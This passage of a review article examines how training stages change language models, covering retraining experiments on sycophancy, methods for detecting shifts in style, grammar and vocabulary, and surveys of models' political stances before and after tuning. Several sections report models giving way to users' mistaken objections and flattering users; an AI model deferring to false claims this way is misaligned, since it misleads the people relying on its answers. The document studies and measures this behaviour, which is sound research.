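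Outsiders can check little of this. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to mention goblins in simple one-turn chats. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5 answered "gorilla" six times and "giraffe" four times. One-word answers are a poor test of a habit that shows up in metaphors, but an outsider would need a great many ordinary conversations to test it better.

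### Retraining on different answers

With open models, researchers can test what caused a difference by rerunning a training stage with a change. Blank and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 7B, which gave way to mistaken users 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. They repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with different data.

The original preference data has two large parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one, each pair has a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs gave a rate of 21%. Training only on the Qwen pairs gave 35% (38% in the paper's appendix), more than training on the full dataset, so most of the rise comes from those pairs.

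The drop to 0.6% with swapped labels rules out the prompts, the texts and the extra training as explanations for the rise. But the swap also lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test, the source of the questions, to 39%, compared with 58% with the original labels. This was partly because the model often failed to name an option in the space allowed. A milder case, with Llama 3.2 1B preferred over Llama 3.1 8B, supports the same conclusion. There the rate fell to 5%, and accuracy was still 54%.

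Blank and colleagues use the reward in DPO to explain why a preference for one Qwen model over another affects how a model responds to objections. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Training therefore increases whatever the preferred model does more often than the rejected one, even if neither does it often. Qwen3-32B gave way in 14% of cases and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%, while the trained model gave way in 35%, far more than either.

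To test this, they trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving way accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

The teachers also differ in ability, though, and the more capable one is usually more sycophantic. The gap between their MMLU accuracies, calculated from the paper's appendix, predicts the students' rates about equally well, with an R² of roughly 0.8. The two explanations conflict only when the more accurate teacher is less sycophantic. The table shows two such pairs, each trained in both directions. The starting checkpoint's rate was 12.5%.

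| Preferred teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The OLMo pair supports Blank and colleagues, since preferring the more sycophantic but less accurate 7B model raised the rate. The Qwen pair contradicts them by a wider margin, since preferring the more accurate 14B model doubled the rate even though that model gave way slightly less often than the other model in the pair. The experiments show that the choice of teachers and the direction of the labels cause the change, but it is less certain which property of the teachers is responsible.

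The objective matters as well as the data. When the researchers used SFT on the preferred answers and ignored the rejected ones, the rate rose to 21%, less than half of the rise under DPO. Six other objectives that learn from a contrast between good and bad answers gave rates from 32% to 45%. (The two highest figures are not equally trustworthy, since the model with 45% often failed to give a readable answer.)

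Reading the data would not have revealed any of this. Only 4% of the dataset consists of conversations with more than one exchange, and a keyword search followed by an automatic check found 11 examples where a user corrects a fact. None of their preferred answers accepts a mistaken objection. A language model scored all the pairs and labeled 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. This is the opposite of the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe, so their account of raters who reward agreement can't explain this case.

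If a word appears more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, the preference data is a plausible cause of a change in the word's use between checkpoints, but equal counts don't rule the data out.

Filtering the training pairs also failed. The researchers ranked the pairs with a method that compares the model's internal activity on each pair with the change that DPO made to the model. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had reduced a different fault by 63%, but here removing 60,000 made no real difference. The researchers also used a second method to pick the 25,000 pairs that would best teach the behaviour, but models trained on those pairs were at most 3 points worse than models trained on 25,000 random pairs.

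Both failures could mean that the methods are bad at finding sycophancy. Training on random subsets gives better evidence that the effect is spread over the whole dataset. The rate grew steadily, from 14% with 10,000 of the Qwen pairs to 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, which matches the official DPO checkpoint. A filter that leaves 200,000 pairs is therefore unlikely to work.

Tülu 3 8B provides the clearest contrast. Its official DPO stage lowered the rate at which the model gives way from 11% to 7%. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the model's own DPO prompts, but replaced the preferred answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answers with ones from Qwen3-0.6B. After this training, the rate rose to 27%. Both models went through DPO, so the name of the stage doesn't identify the cause. The effect depends on which answers the stage contrasts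 and how the objective uses them.

### Other tests point to a different stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three published tests of sycophancy on the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The tests measure whether a model gives in to rebuttals on mathematics and medical questions, agrees with a user's stated opinions, and flatters users who ask for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

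Three of the four increases are in Olmo 3, one on each test, and the fourth is in Tülu 3. So both studies found that DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic and had mixed effects on Tülu 3, though the effect sizes they report differ.

The wording of the objections is probably part of the reason. The 12% and 32% figures come from 11 wordings that reject the answer without naming another. Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a specific wrong option. With those, Olmo 3's rate was already 97.5% after SFT, which left little room for it to rise, and it was 96.7% after DPO. The rebuttals in the test that Yang and colleagues used can also suggest an answer ("I think it's..."), and Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint already gave way to 60% of them.

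The 92% figure is also less striking than it looks. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Olmo 3 scored 79.6% after SFT and 93.5% at the end of training. The score after SFT was 85% of the final score, but its excess over 50% was only 68% of the final excess. Most of the later increase came from RLVR, which neither side of the argument about preferences usually blames.

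Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. Adding this direction to the activity could make answers more or less sycophantic, though only weakly in Olmo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The averages for SFT and preference data were similar, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT data. They conclude that models are exposed to the most sycophancy during SFT, but warn that the measure does not prove a cause.

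Total exposure can't distinguish the two versions of the swapped-label experiment. Both exposed the model to exactly the same texts, yet one raised the rate and the other lowered it. Yang and colleagues also note that other models, themselves preference-tuned, wrote much of the SFT data. As with the goblins, SFT may be passing on what an earlier model learned from a reward.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* identifies a problem with using the rate of changed answers as the outcome. A model changes its answer only if the objection moves it by more than the answer's lead over the alternative, so training could raise the rate by making the model either more deferential or less sure of its answers. When a user put a wrong suggestion in the question itself, tuned models often changed their answers less than their base models did, mainly because they had started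 out surer of them. A retraining study that reports only the rate of changed answers can show that the data caused more changes, but not that it caused more deference. Measuring each student's confidence before the objection would help to separate greater deference from lower confidence.

### The minimum experiment

A causal test of a word habit needs the same starting checkpoint for every run, one change to the data, and several random seeds. Suppose we suspect that a preference dataset taught a model to overuse "furthermore". Three versions of the data would be enough:

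1. The original pairs.
2. The same pairs, with "furthermore" replaced in just enough preferred answers to make it equally common in preferred and rejected ones.
3. The same pairs, with an equal number of replacements of an unrelated word.

All the runs use the same objective, number of steps and settings. If the habit is weaker with the second version than with the other two, the imbalance in "furthermore" helped cause it. The third version controls for any effect of editing the answers. Swapping all the labels would be a stronger intervention, but it also teaches the model to prefer worse answers, as the fall in MMLU accuracy showed.

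Starting from the same checkpoint matters because the same data can affect two models very differently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on two OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Both learned from the same saved answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint's test score rose by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one's by 2.9. If the two runs had also used different data, the researchers could easily have attributed the difference to the data.

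It also helps to confirm that the intended change reached the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared four versions of a reinforcement learning run that used the same data, steps, seed and hardware and differed only in what the reward included. One version gave random rewards, to show what the training would do without a useful signal. In a pilot, a missing field set one part of a version's reward to zero, turning it into a different version, and the program reported no error. For the "furthermore" test, the equivalent check is to count the word in the final training files.

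Several seeds are needed because training is partly random. In an extreme case, Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times and let it choose its own reward, with two ways of asking for the reward and 30 seeds for each. The runs all started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but some ended up claiming human-like feelings, and one professed loyalty to a political party. Zhong calls it a toy project, and training on fixed pairs should vary much less, but measuring how much less takes more than one run.

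Blank and colleagues report margins of error, mostly below one percentage point, that account for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs. That variation wouldn't matter for a gap as large as the one between 35% and 0.6%, but it might for the gap between 17.9% and 11.9% in the OLMo pair.

Suppose the rate of "furthermore" varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 per 10,000 words, and the rate is 4 lower after we edit the data. With one run per version, the standard error of the difference is 2.1, so the fall could easily be luck. We also couldn't estimate the standard deviation without more seeds. With five runs per version, the standard error is 0.95 and the 95% interval for the fall is about 1.8 to 6.2. Generating more text from each model wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same few runs more precisely.

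If the habit remains after the edit, the imbalance in that word was not necessary for it. The rest of the data might still be responsible, as the sycophancy study showed, and the next thing to vary would be which models wrote the answers. Training three versions with five seeds each takes 15 runs, as many as Blank and colleagues trained to compare teachers.

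## How can changes in grammar, and changes nobody listed, be found?

Searching for words such as "furthermore" can't reveal a habit of using a certain kind of clause, because no single word marks the clause. To count grammatical constructions, researchers use software to parse every sentence. Other methods need no list of words or constructions, so they can find changes that nobody thought to count.

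### Grammar in base and tuned models

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave Llama 3's base and tuned models about the first 500 words of human texts in six genres, from academic papers to television scripts, and had them write 500 more. They compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next, using 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber compiled to describe styles of English.

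The tuned models, including GPT-4o, used present participial clauses (as in "he danced around the ring, *evading* the blows") at 2 to 5 times the human rate. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Llama's base models were closer to the human rates on both. Tuning therefore seems to have moved Llama towards dense, noun-heavy prose, even in genres where people write informally.

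A classifier that added up the features could still tell the base models' texts from human texts about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did considerably better on the base models. Their texts use individual features at human-like rates but combine them in ways that human texts don't.

Milička and colleagues also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, matched human style best overall on their six scales. But decoding affects the results too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode did very well at temperature 1 and came second to last at temperature 0. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares the grammar of older base models and newer tuned ones, so the differences it finds could come from newer pretraining as well as from tuning.

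*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) studied how often a reply reuses the grammar of the message it answers. Eight pairs of base and tuned Llama and Gemma models took over one speaker's part in 707 short human dialogues. A parser broke every turn into grammatical rules, such as "this noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun". For each rule in a human turn, Eberstadt checked whether the reply also used it.

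Across the eight pairs, the base models reused 14% to 17% of the rules and the tuned models 19% to 26%. In a statistical model of the individual rules, the odds of reuse were 1.56 times as high after tuning. But the tuned replies contained a greater number of distinct rules, and a reply with more rules will match more of any message. With that number held constant, the odds after tuning were 0.60 times as high as before.

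Another check gave a similar result: tuned replies overlapped more than base replies did, even with human turns from unrelated conversations. Replacing the unrelated turn with the real one multiplied the odds of a match by about 3.2 for base models but only 2.4 for tuned ones. Some of that increase may occur because people and models tend to use similar phrases when discussing the same topic.

### When the total and its parts move in opposite directions

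Eberstadt's two odds ratios don't contradict each other. Some invented figures show how both can be true:

| | Reuse in short replies | Reuse in long replies | Share of replies that are long | Reuse overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14.0% |
| Tuned | 8% | 25% | 70% | 19.9% |

Tuning lowered reuse in both short and long replies, but the overall rate rose because far more of the replies were long. This is a composition effect, a change in an overall figure caused by a change in the mix of its parts.

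A total of this kind is a weighted average, Σ w × r, where w is a group's share of the replies and r is the rate within that group. Its change between two checkpoints splits exactly into two sums:

change = Σ w̄ × Δr + Σ r̄ × Δw

Δ means the tuned value minus the base value, and a bar means the average of the two. In the example, changes within groups contribute −3.35 points and the change in mix contributes +9.25, which together give the observed rise of 5.9.

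People who talk to the model encounter the overall rate, and the longer replies are a real effect of tuning. To tell whether tuning made the model more inclined to copy sentence structure, a reader needs the figures within groups. Even those are only descriptive, because tuning also determines which replies are long. Only a third of the tuned Gemma 3 27B's replies fell within the range of sizes it shared with its base version, so a comparison at equal size leaves out most of what that model normally writes.

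The comparison with people also reverses once reply size is held equal. Without that control, every tuned model reused more of the preceding turn's grammar than the human speaker it replaced, while the base models were at or slightly above the human level. With it, all the base models reused more than the human speakers, with odds 2 to 2.5 times as high, and three of the tuned Gemma models were level with the human speakers.

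Ming and colleagues found a composition effect in their study of vocabulary in PubMed abstracts. They looked up the origins of the words that models prefer and compared Romance words, which come from French or Latin (such as "enhance" and "nuanced"), with Germanic ones. With few exceptions, tuning increased the Romance share within nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in all six model families. The total share over all four word classes also rose in most families, but it fell in Llama. Llama's nouns and adverbs became more Romance, but they also made up less of the text after tuning, which outweighed the increases.

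Reporting only totals would have made Llama look like an exception to the trend. Ming and colleagues suggest that the trend may be a move towards a "language of prestige", since French was once the language of England's rulers, but they call this only one possible interpretation. The mix of sentence types can change as well as the mix of word classes, so some of the shift may come from tuned models writing more concluding sentences.

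The same caution applies to Reinhart and colleagues' rates. A tuned model that summarises a television scene instead of continuing its dialogue will use more nominalisations, even if its dialogue is just like the base model's. Separating dialogue from narration before counting would show how much of the difference this explains. None of these grammatical studies includes a checkpoint between the base model and the finished one.

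### Scoring the same text under both checkpoints

If the outputs differ in length and content, one remedy is to stop comparing outputs. A researcher can take a fixed text, have both checkpoints calculate the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and subtract:

d = ln p(token | tuned) − ln p(token | base)

If "furthermore" has a probability of 2% under the base model and 12% under the tuned model, the log ratio d is ln 6, or about 1.8. The values of d show where in the text the models' probabilities differ. They involve no sampling noise, so they can reveal a change from 0.1% to 0.3% that would take thousands of sampled answers to detect. Summing d over each answer generated by the tuned model at temperature 1, then averaging across answers, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned model from the base model.

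In an early example, Juzek and Ward's 2024 test, Llama 2's chat model had lower scores than its base model on both human and ChatGPT abstracts. Their printed formula multiplies each log-probability by the probability itself, as the formula for entropy does. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions, so it is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, even if the text continues with a different one. The chat model's lower scores may therefore partly reflect more concentrated predictions rather than a better fit to the abstracts. Using the plain log-probability would avoid this ambiguity.

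The method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also tests a model on text that the model might never have written. If tuning mainly changed how answers begin, a text with an opening from another source will hide most of the effect.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used token probabilities to search for differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One version wrote answers, and the researchers compared both versions' next-token predictions at every position in those answers. At each position, they divided the divergence between the two predictions by the sum of the predictions' entropies. They then picked the positions with the highest ratios and sampled 20 short continuations from each version there. A language model described how the continuations differed.

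The differences were mostly in formatting. In all 20 continuations, one version put two dollar signs around a formula where the other put one. Kempf and colleagues suspect that token-level methods have trouble finding anything more abstract. Their scoring rule probably contributed, because dividing by the entropies raises the scores of places where each model is nearly certain of a different token, as happens with formatting conventions. If a training stage made forty words slightly more likely, that change would never reach the top of the list. Averaging d for each word over a large text would be a better way to find it.

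### Testing whether two sets of answers differ at all

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test in *Model Equality Testing* uses a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If b and b′ are two base answers to a prompt, and t and t′ are two tuned answers, the squared distance between the models is:

MMD² = E[k(b, b′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 × E[k(b, t)]

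MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E means the average over many such pairs. If the models are identical, answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, so the distance is zero. A permutation test then shows whether the distance is larger than chance would produce.

The kernel determines what the test can detect. A kernel that compares only whether a program accepts each answer will miss every change in style. A kernel that counts exact matches between whole answers can in theory detect any difference, but long answers almost never match exactly, so the test would need an enormous sample. In *Model Equality Testing*, the most successful kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, its median power to detect compressed or watermarked models was 77.4%. However, this kernel is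 sensitive to small shifts. If a tuned model adds one word at the start of its answer, all the later tokens move by one position and stop matching.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) calculates MMD separately for different kinds of text, including conversation, how-to guides and news, to show which kinds models differ on most. *You've Changed* (2025) instead measures a set of language features in every text and runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature. The test compares the feature's whole distribution in the two samples, so it can detect changes that an average would miss. For example, if both models' sentences average 20 words, but the base model's range from 5 to 40 and the tuned model's from 15 to 25, the test can still find a difference.

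A classifier trained on labelled answers from both models can serve the same purpose. If it identifies which model answered new prompts better than guessing would, the outputs differ. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used classifiers trained on 10,000 texts per model to tell the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B apart with 96.8% accuracy. But the base models in their study generally continued web pages, while the tuned models answered chat requests. If that was also true of the Qwen comparison, the classifier may have learned to recognise the kind of prompt rather than the model.

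The control for decoding is more reassuring. Classifiers could barely tell apart text that a tuned Llama model generated with four different sampling methods, reaching at most 59.6% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. The methods might be easier to tell apart with a base model, since decoding settings affect base models more.

Even trivial differences in training can be detected, so detecting a difference is less informative than it may seem. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three small models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Model Equality Testing* fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for only 42 steps, and the kernel test detected the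 change in continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

Answers from checkpoints before and after a training stage will differ, so a classifier that separates an SFT checkpoint from a DPO checkpoint may rely only on differences unrelated to preferences. Its accuracy at separating two runs of the same stage with different seeds would be a better baseline than chance.

### Having a language model describe the differences

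A language model can read pairs of answers and propose differences in plain words. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, turned this into a procedure with a statistical check:

1. Group the prompts by topic, and have both models answer all of them.
2. Split each group's prompts into two parts.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one part, and have it write one hypothesis about how the two models differ.
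4. Give another language model the hypothesis and single answers from the other part, without revealing their source. It scores from 0 to 100 how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and control the false discovery rate over all the hypotheses.

They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

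To test the procedure on known differences, they compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses per persona passed the check, and in every run at least one named the persona. But only about 65% of the topic groups produced a hypothesis that named it. The other hypotheses mostly described related but less specific traits, and their average AUC was still 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona.

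A hypothesis can therefore pass the check without describing what changed. Pope and colleagues explain that passing means the description helps another model guess the source of new answers, not that every clause in it is true. The hypotheses also tend to combine several differences. According to one, a Llama base model digresses, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses harmful statements, while a version trained on another model's reasoning works step by step and mentions its limits as an AI. The step-by-step reasoning alone could be enough to tell the two models' answers apart, and testing each clause separately would show whether it is.

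The procedure can find changes that a fixed test misses. After ten edits to the facts stored in a Llama model, a yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but according to the descriptions, the edited model kept drifting to the topics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the edits was about Tirana, the capital of Albania.

For a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from personality prompts passed. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts for completing text about people and other subjects, where the model more often left blanks or gave wrong facts. The lack of passing hypotheses on the personality prompts is good evidence against large changes in responses to them, but not against small ones. A kernel test would quite possibly have detected a difference on the same prompts.

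### Comparing features inside a reader model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "mentions of dogs". In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one to compare texts. They ran the answers from all the models through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features were active anywhere in each answer. For each feature, they calculated the share of each model's answers that activated it, then subtracted one model's share from the other's. A language model then relabelled the features with the largest differences and summarised them.

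On average, the resulting hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models, and generating them took one-eighth to one-half as many tokens. The reduction is largest when many models are compared, because each answer goes through the reader only once.

The method can also search training data. In 10,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts were correlated with a feature for hope in the answers. Jiang and colleagues traced this correlation to "I hope it is correct", the phrase that Murray and colleagues removed in their retraining experiment. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one. Tests with new prompts then showed that problems that had several parts and involved a character triggered the phrase, even in some coding questions.

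The comparison can find only changes that the autoencoder has a feature for. About 4,000 of its original 65,536 features are missing, and these may be ones that its developer removed because they were harmful. If so, a change in harmful content could go unnoticed. Longer answers also inflate the share of answers that activate a feature, just as they inflate the share that contain a word.

### How the methods compare

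Kempf and colleagues made the first direct comparison between descriptions from a language model and descriptions from autoencoder features. They used each method to generate hypotheses about how the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts differed, and a language model judged the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found that it applied. Its accuracy is how often the judge picked the right model on those prompts, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

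They compared a Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice, a Gemma model before and after training to assume its user is a woman, and the two Gemini versions. The two methods did about equally well on most measures. The table shows averages for the measures on which they differed more.

| Measure | Models | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
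| Frequency | Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interest (1–5) | Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction (1–5) | Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |

The only difference between the methods that appeared in all three comparisons was that the language model's descriptions were more abstract. For example, the language model wrote that the newer Gemini "uses tables", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model reported that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

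These results are less favourable to autoencoders than Jiang and colleagues' were, partly because Kempf and colleagues built a better language-model method to compare them with. The two studies also measure success differently. In Kempf and colleagues' terms, the size of difference that Jiang and colleagues report is roughly:

size = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first describes a rare but reliable habit and the second is barely better than a guess, so reporting frequency and accuracy separately is more useful.

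Neither method discovered that the Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. Both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The assumption did appear when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. But a method that relies on outputs can find a behavior only if the prompts bring it out, and only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave this one much opportunity to show. Even with 200 new answers to each of those 57 prompts, the judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either version, with no significant difference between the two.

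### From a description to a measurement

A two-sample test makes few assumptions about what changed, but a positive result doesn't identify the change. Identifying it takes a description, which is only a guess until someone checks it. Even if every description on a list passes its check, the list may still leave out the most important change.

The best check is to turn the description into something a simple program can count. Kempf and colleagues did this for the tables and found them in 0.7% of the older Gemini version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. A countable difference can be tested in the same way as a word, at every checkpoint, with confidence intervals from resampling prompts. Vaguer descriptions, such as "more nuanced", still need a judge, and judges can be inconsistent. One of Kempf and colleagues' judges labeled the phrase "especially for women" as implying a female user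 in one travel guide but not in another.

A classifier can then show how much the descriptions have left out. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four tuned models had written an answer, and it was right 96.3% of the time. When they told the models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell only to 91.4%, so formatting explained little of what set the models apart. The same test would work on two checkpoints. We have missed some changes if a classifier can still separate the checkpoints after we remove or match every difference we have described, and does so better than it separates two runs with different seeds.

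## What did tuning change in opinions and values?

The same opinion can be worded in many ways. "We should admit more people" and "closing the border would be a mistake" take the same side with almost no words in common. Researchers therefore compare opinions by counting stances, the positions that answers take on a stated question, such as whether a country should stop immigration. A person or a language model codes each answer, for instance as support, neutral or oppose, and researchers compare the share of answers in each category instead of a word's rate. If support rises from 40% to 55% at SFT, the stage contrast is +15 points.

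### Survey answers before and after tuning

The first large comparisons used multiple-choice surveys, which don't require a person to categorize the answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 questions from US opinion polls. They took the probability of each option letter as the next token, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their alignment score is 1 when a model's distribution matches a group's exactly, and it falls as probability has to move further along the answer scale to make the two match.

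The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals and to people who were wealthy and well educated. This suggests that tuning made the models more liberal, but the scores for one base and one tuned model are less simple:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
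| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

After tuning, the model matched every group's answers less closely, though the drop was smallest for liberals. One reason is that the tuned model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that splits 50 to 50 is 10 points away from the group, while a model that always gives the group's more popular answer is 40 points away. The score therefore depends on both which answer a model favours and how much probability it puts on that answer.

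Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey and found that answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over all orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. A model that answers this way will seem to represent any group whose answers are evenly split, such as moderates and people on low incomes in the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used.

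Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift could be an artefact of the same kind. But Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and report that the results held, so the two groups disagree about the tuned models. The finding that base models appear to resemble moderates is weaker than the finding of a liberal shift.

### Forced choices and open answers

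Multiple choice also differs from how people use chatbots. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten tuned models on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. When models were not told to choose, even the most compliant one failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four never picked one. In a sample of the responses that picked no option, 63% argued both sides and 6% refused outright.

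They then asked two of the models for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance, and had GPT-4 classify the stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

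Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Across ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice request, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. In free text, the figures were 13 and 10.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) ranked the values favoured by ten models, including base models. They inferred one ranking from short decisions about everyday dilemmas and another from the order of arguments in longer answers. The two rankings were only weakly correlated, and tuning modestly improved the match. Some of the mismatch may come from the measures, since choosing an action and deciding which argument to put first are different tasks.

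*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as a consistent basis for large comparisons, noting that models' political leanings tend to go in the same direction across different tests. The defence is reasonable when the format affects all the models alike. It is weaker when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because tuning changes how a model handles the format.

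Open answers avoid this constraint but need a coder that can label an answer "none of these". The two-step method in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) first collects a free answer, then uses a model to judge whether that answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options. People should check a sample of the codes from each checkpoint, because a coder, like a word tagger, may make more errors on one checkpoint's text than on another's.

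### When a base model gives no answer

Base models often reply to a question with more questions, or with text that takes no position. Suppose 20% of a base model's answers are valid, and 60% of those agree with a statement. After tuning, every answer is valid and 70% agree. Reporting this as a 10-point rise would be misleading, because the 60% describes only a fifth of the base model's answers.

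If v is the share of valid answers and a is the share of those that agree, the agreement rate that the model would have had if every answer had been valid lies between two bounds:

v × a ≤ rate ≤ v × a + (1 − v)

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing answers would have agreed, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have. Here the bounds are 12% and 92%, so the tuned model's 70% may not be a change. If 90% of the answers had been valid, the bounds would be 54% and 64%, and 70% would be a rise of at least 6 points.

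The rate between the bounds is hypothetical because a model that rambles may have no underlying answer. A study can always report that 12% of all answers clearly agreed, but tuning could raise that figure just by teaching the model to answer the question.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models scored left of centre. The base models did not, but they answered so incoherently that Rozado calls their results inconclusive. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on such tests, although they leaned very mildly left on three other measures. Random answers would explain the difference, because they pull a test score towards the middle.

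*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) keeps only the European survey questions that every model answered, so all the models are compared on the same questions. Those questions are still a selected sample, though. If the base model answers only when an issue is uncontroversial, the comparison will leave out the issues on which tuning might have mattered most.

Few-shot prompts can raise the share of valid answers. Nair and Wang gave their base models three examples. A study should rotate the examples so that each answer appears equally often, which limits the bias they introduce.

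Santurkar and colleagues instead read the probability the model gave each option. This always produces a number, but it can hide the same problem. If a base model gives "A" a probability of 1.2% and "B" 0.8%, rescaling turns these into 60% and 40%, although 98% of the probability went to something else. Studies should report the options' combined probability with the result, just as they should report the share of valid answers.

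When neither method gives a usable measurement of the base model, a study can report the bounds, however wide, or start its comparison at the SFT checkpoint. Starting there allows a sound comparison of the later stages but doesn't show what SFT changed.

### Tracing stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained their own models so they could choose the data at each stage. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers per question at many points in training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

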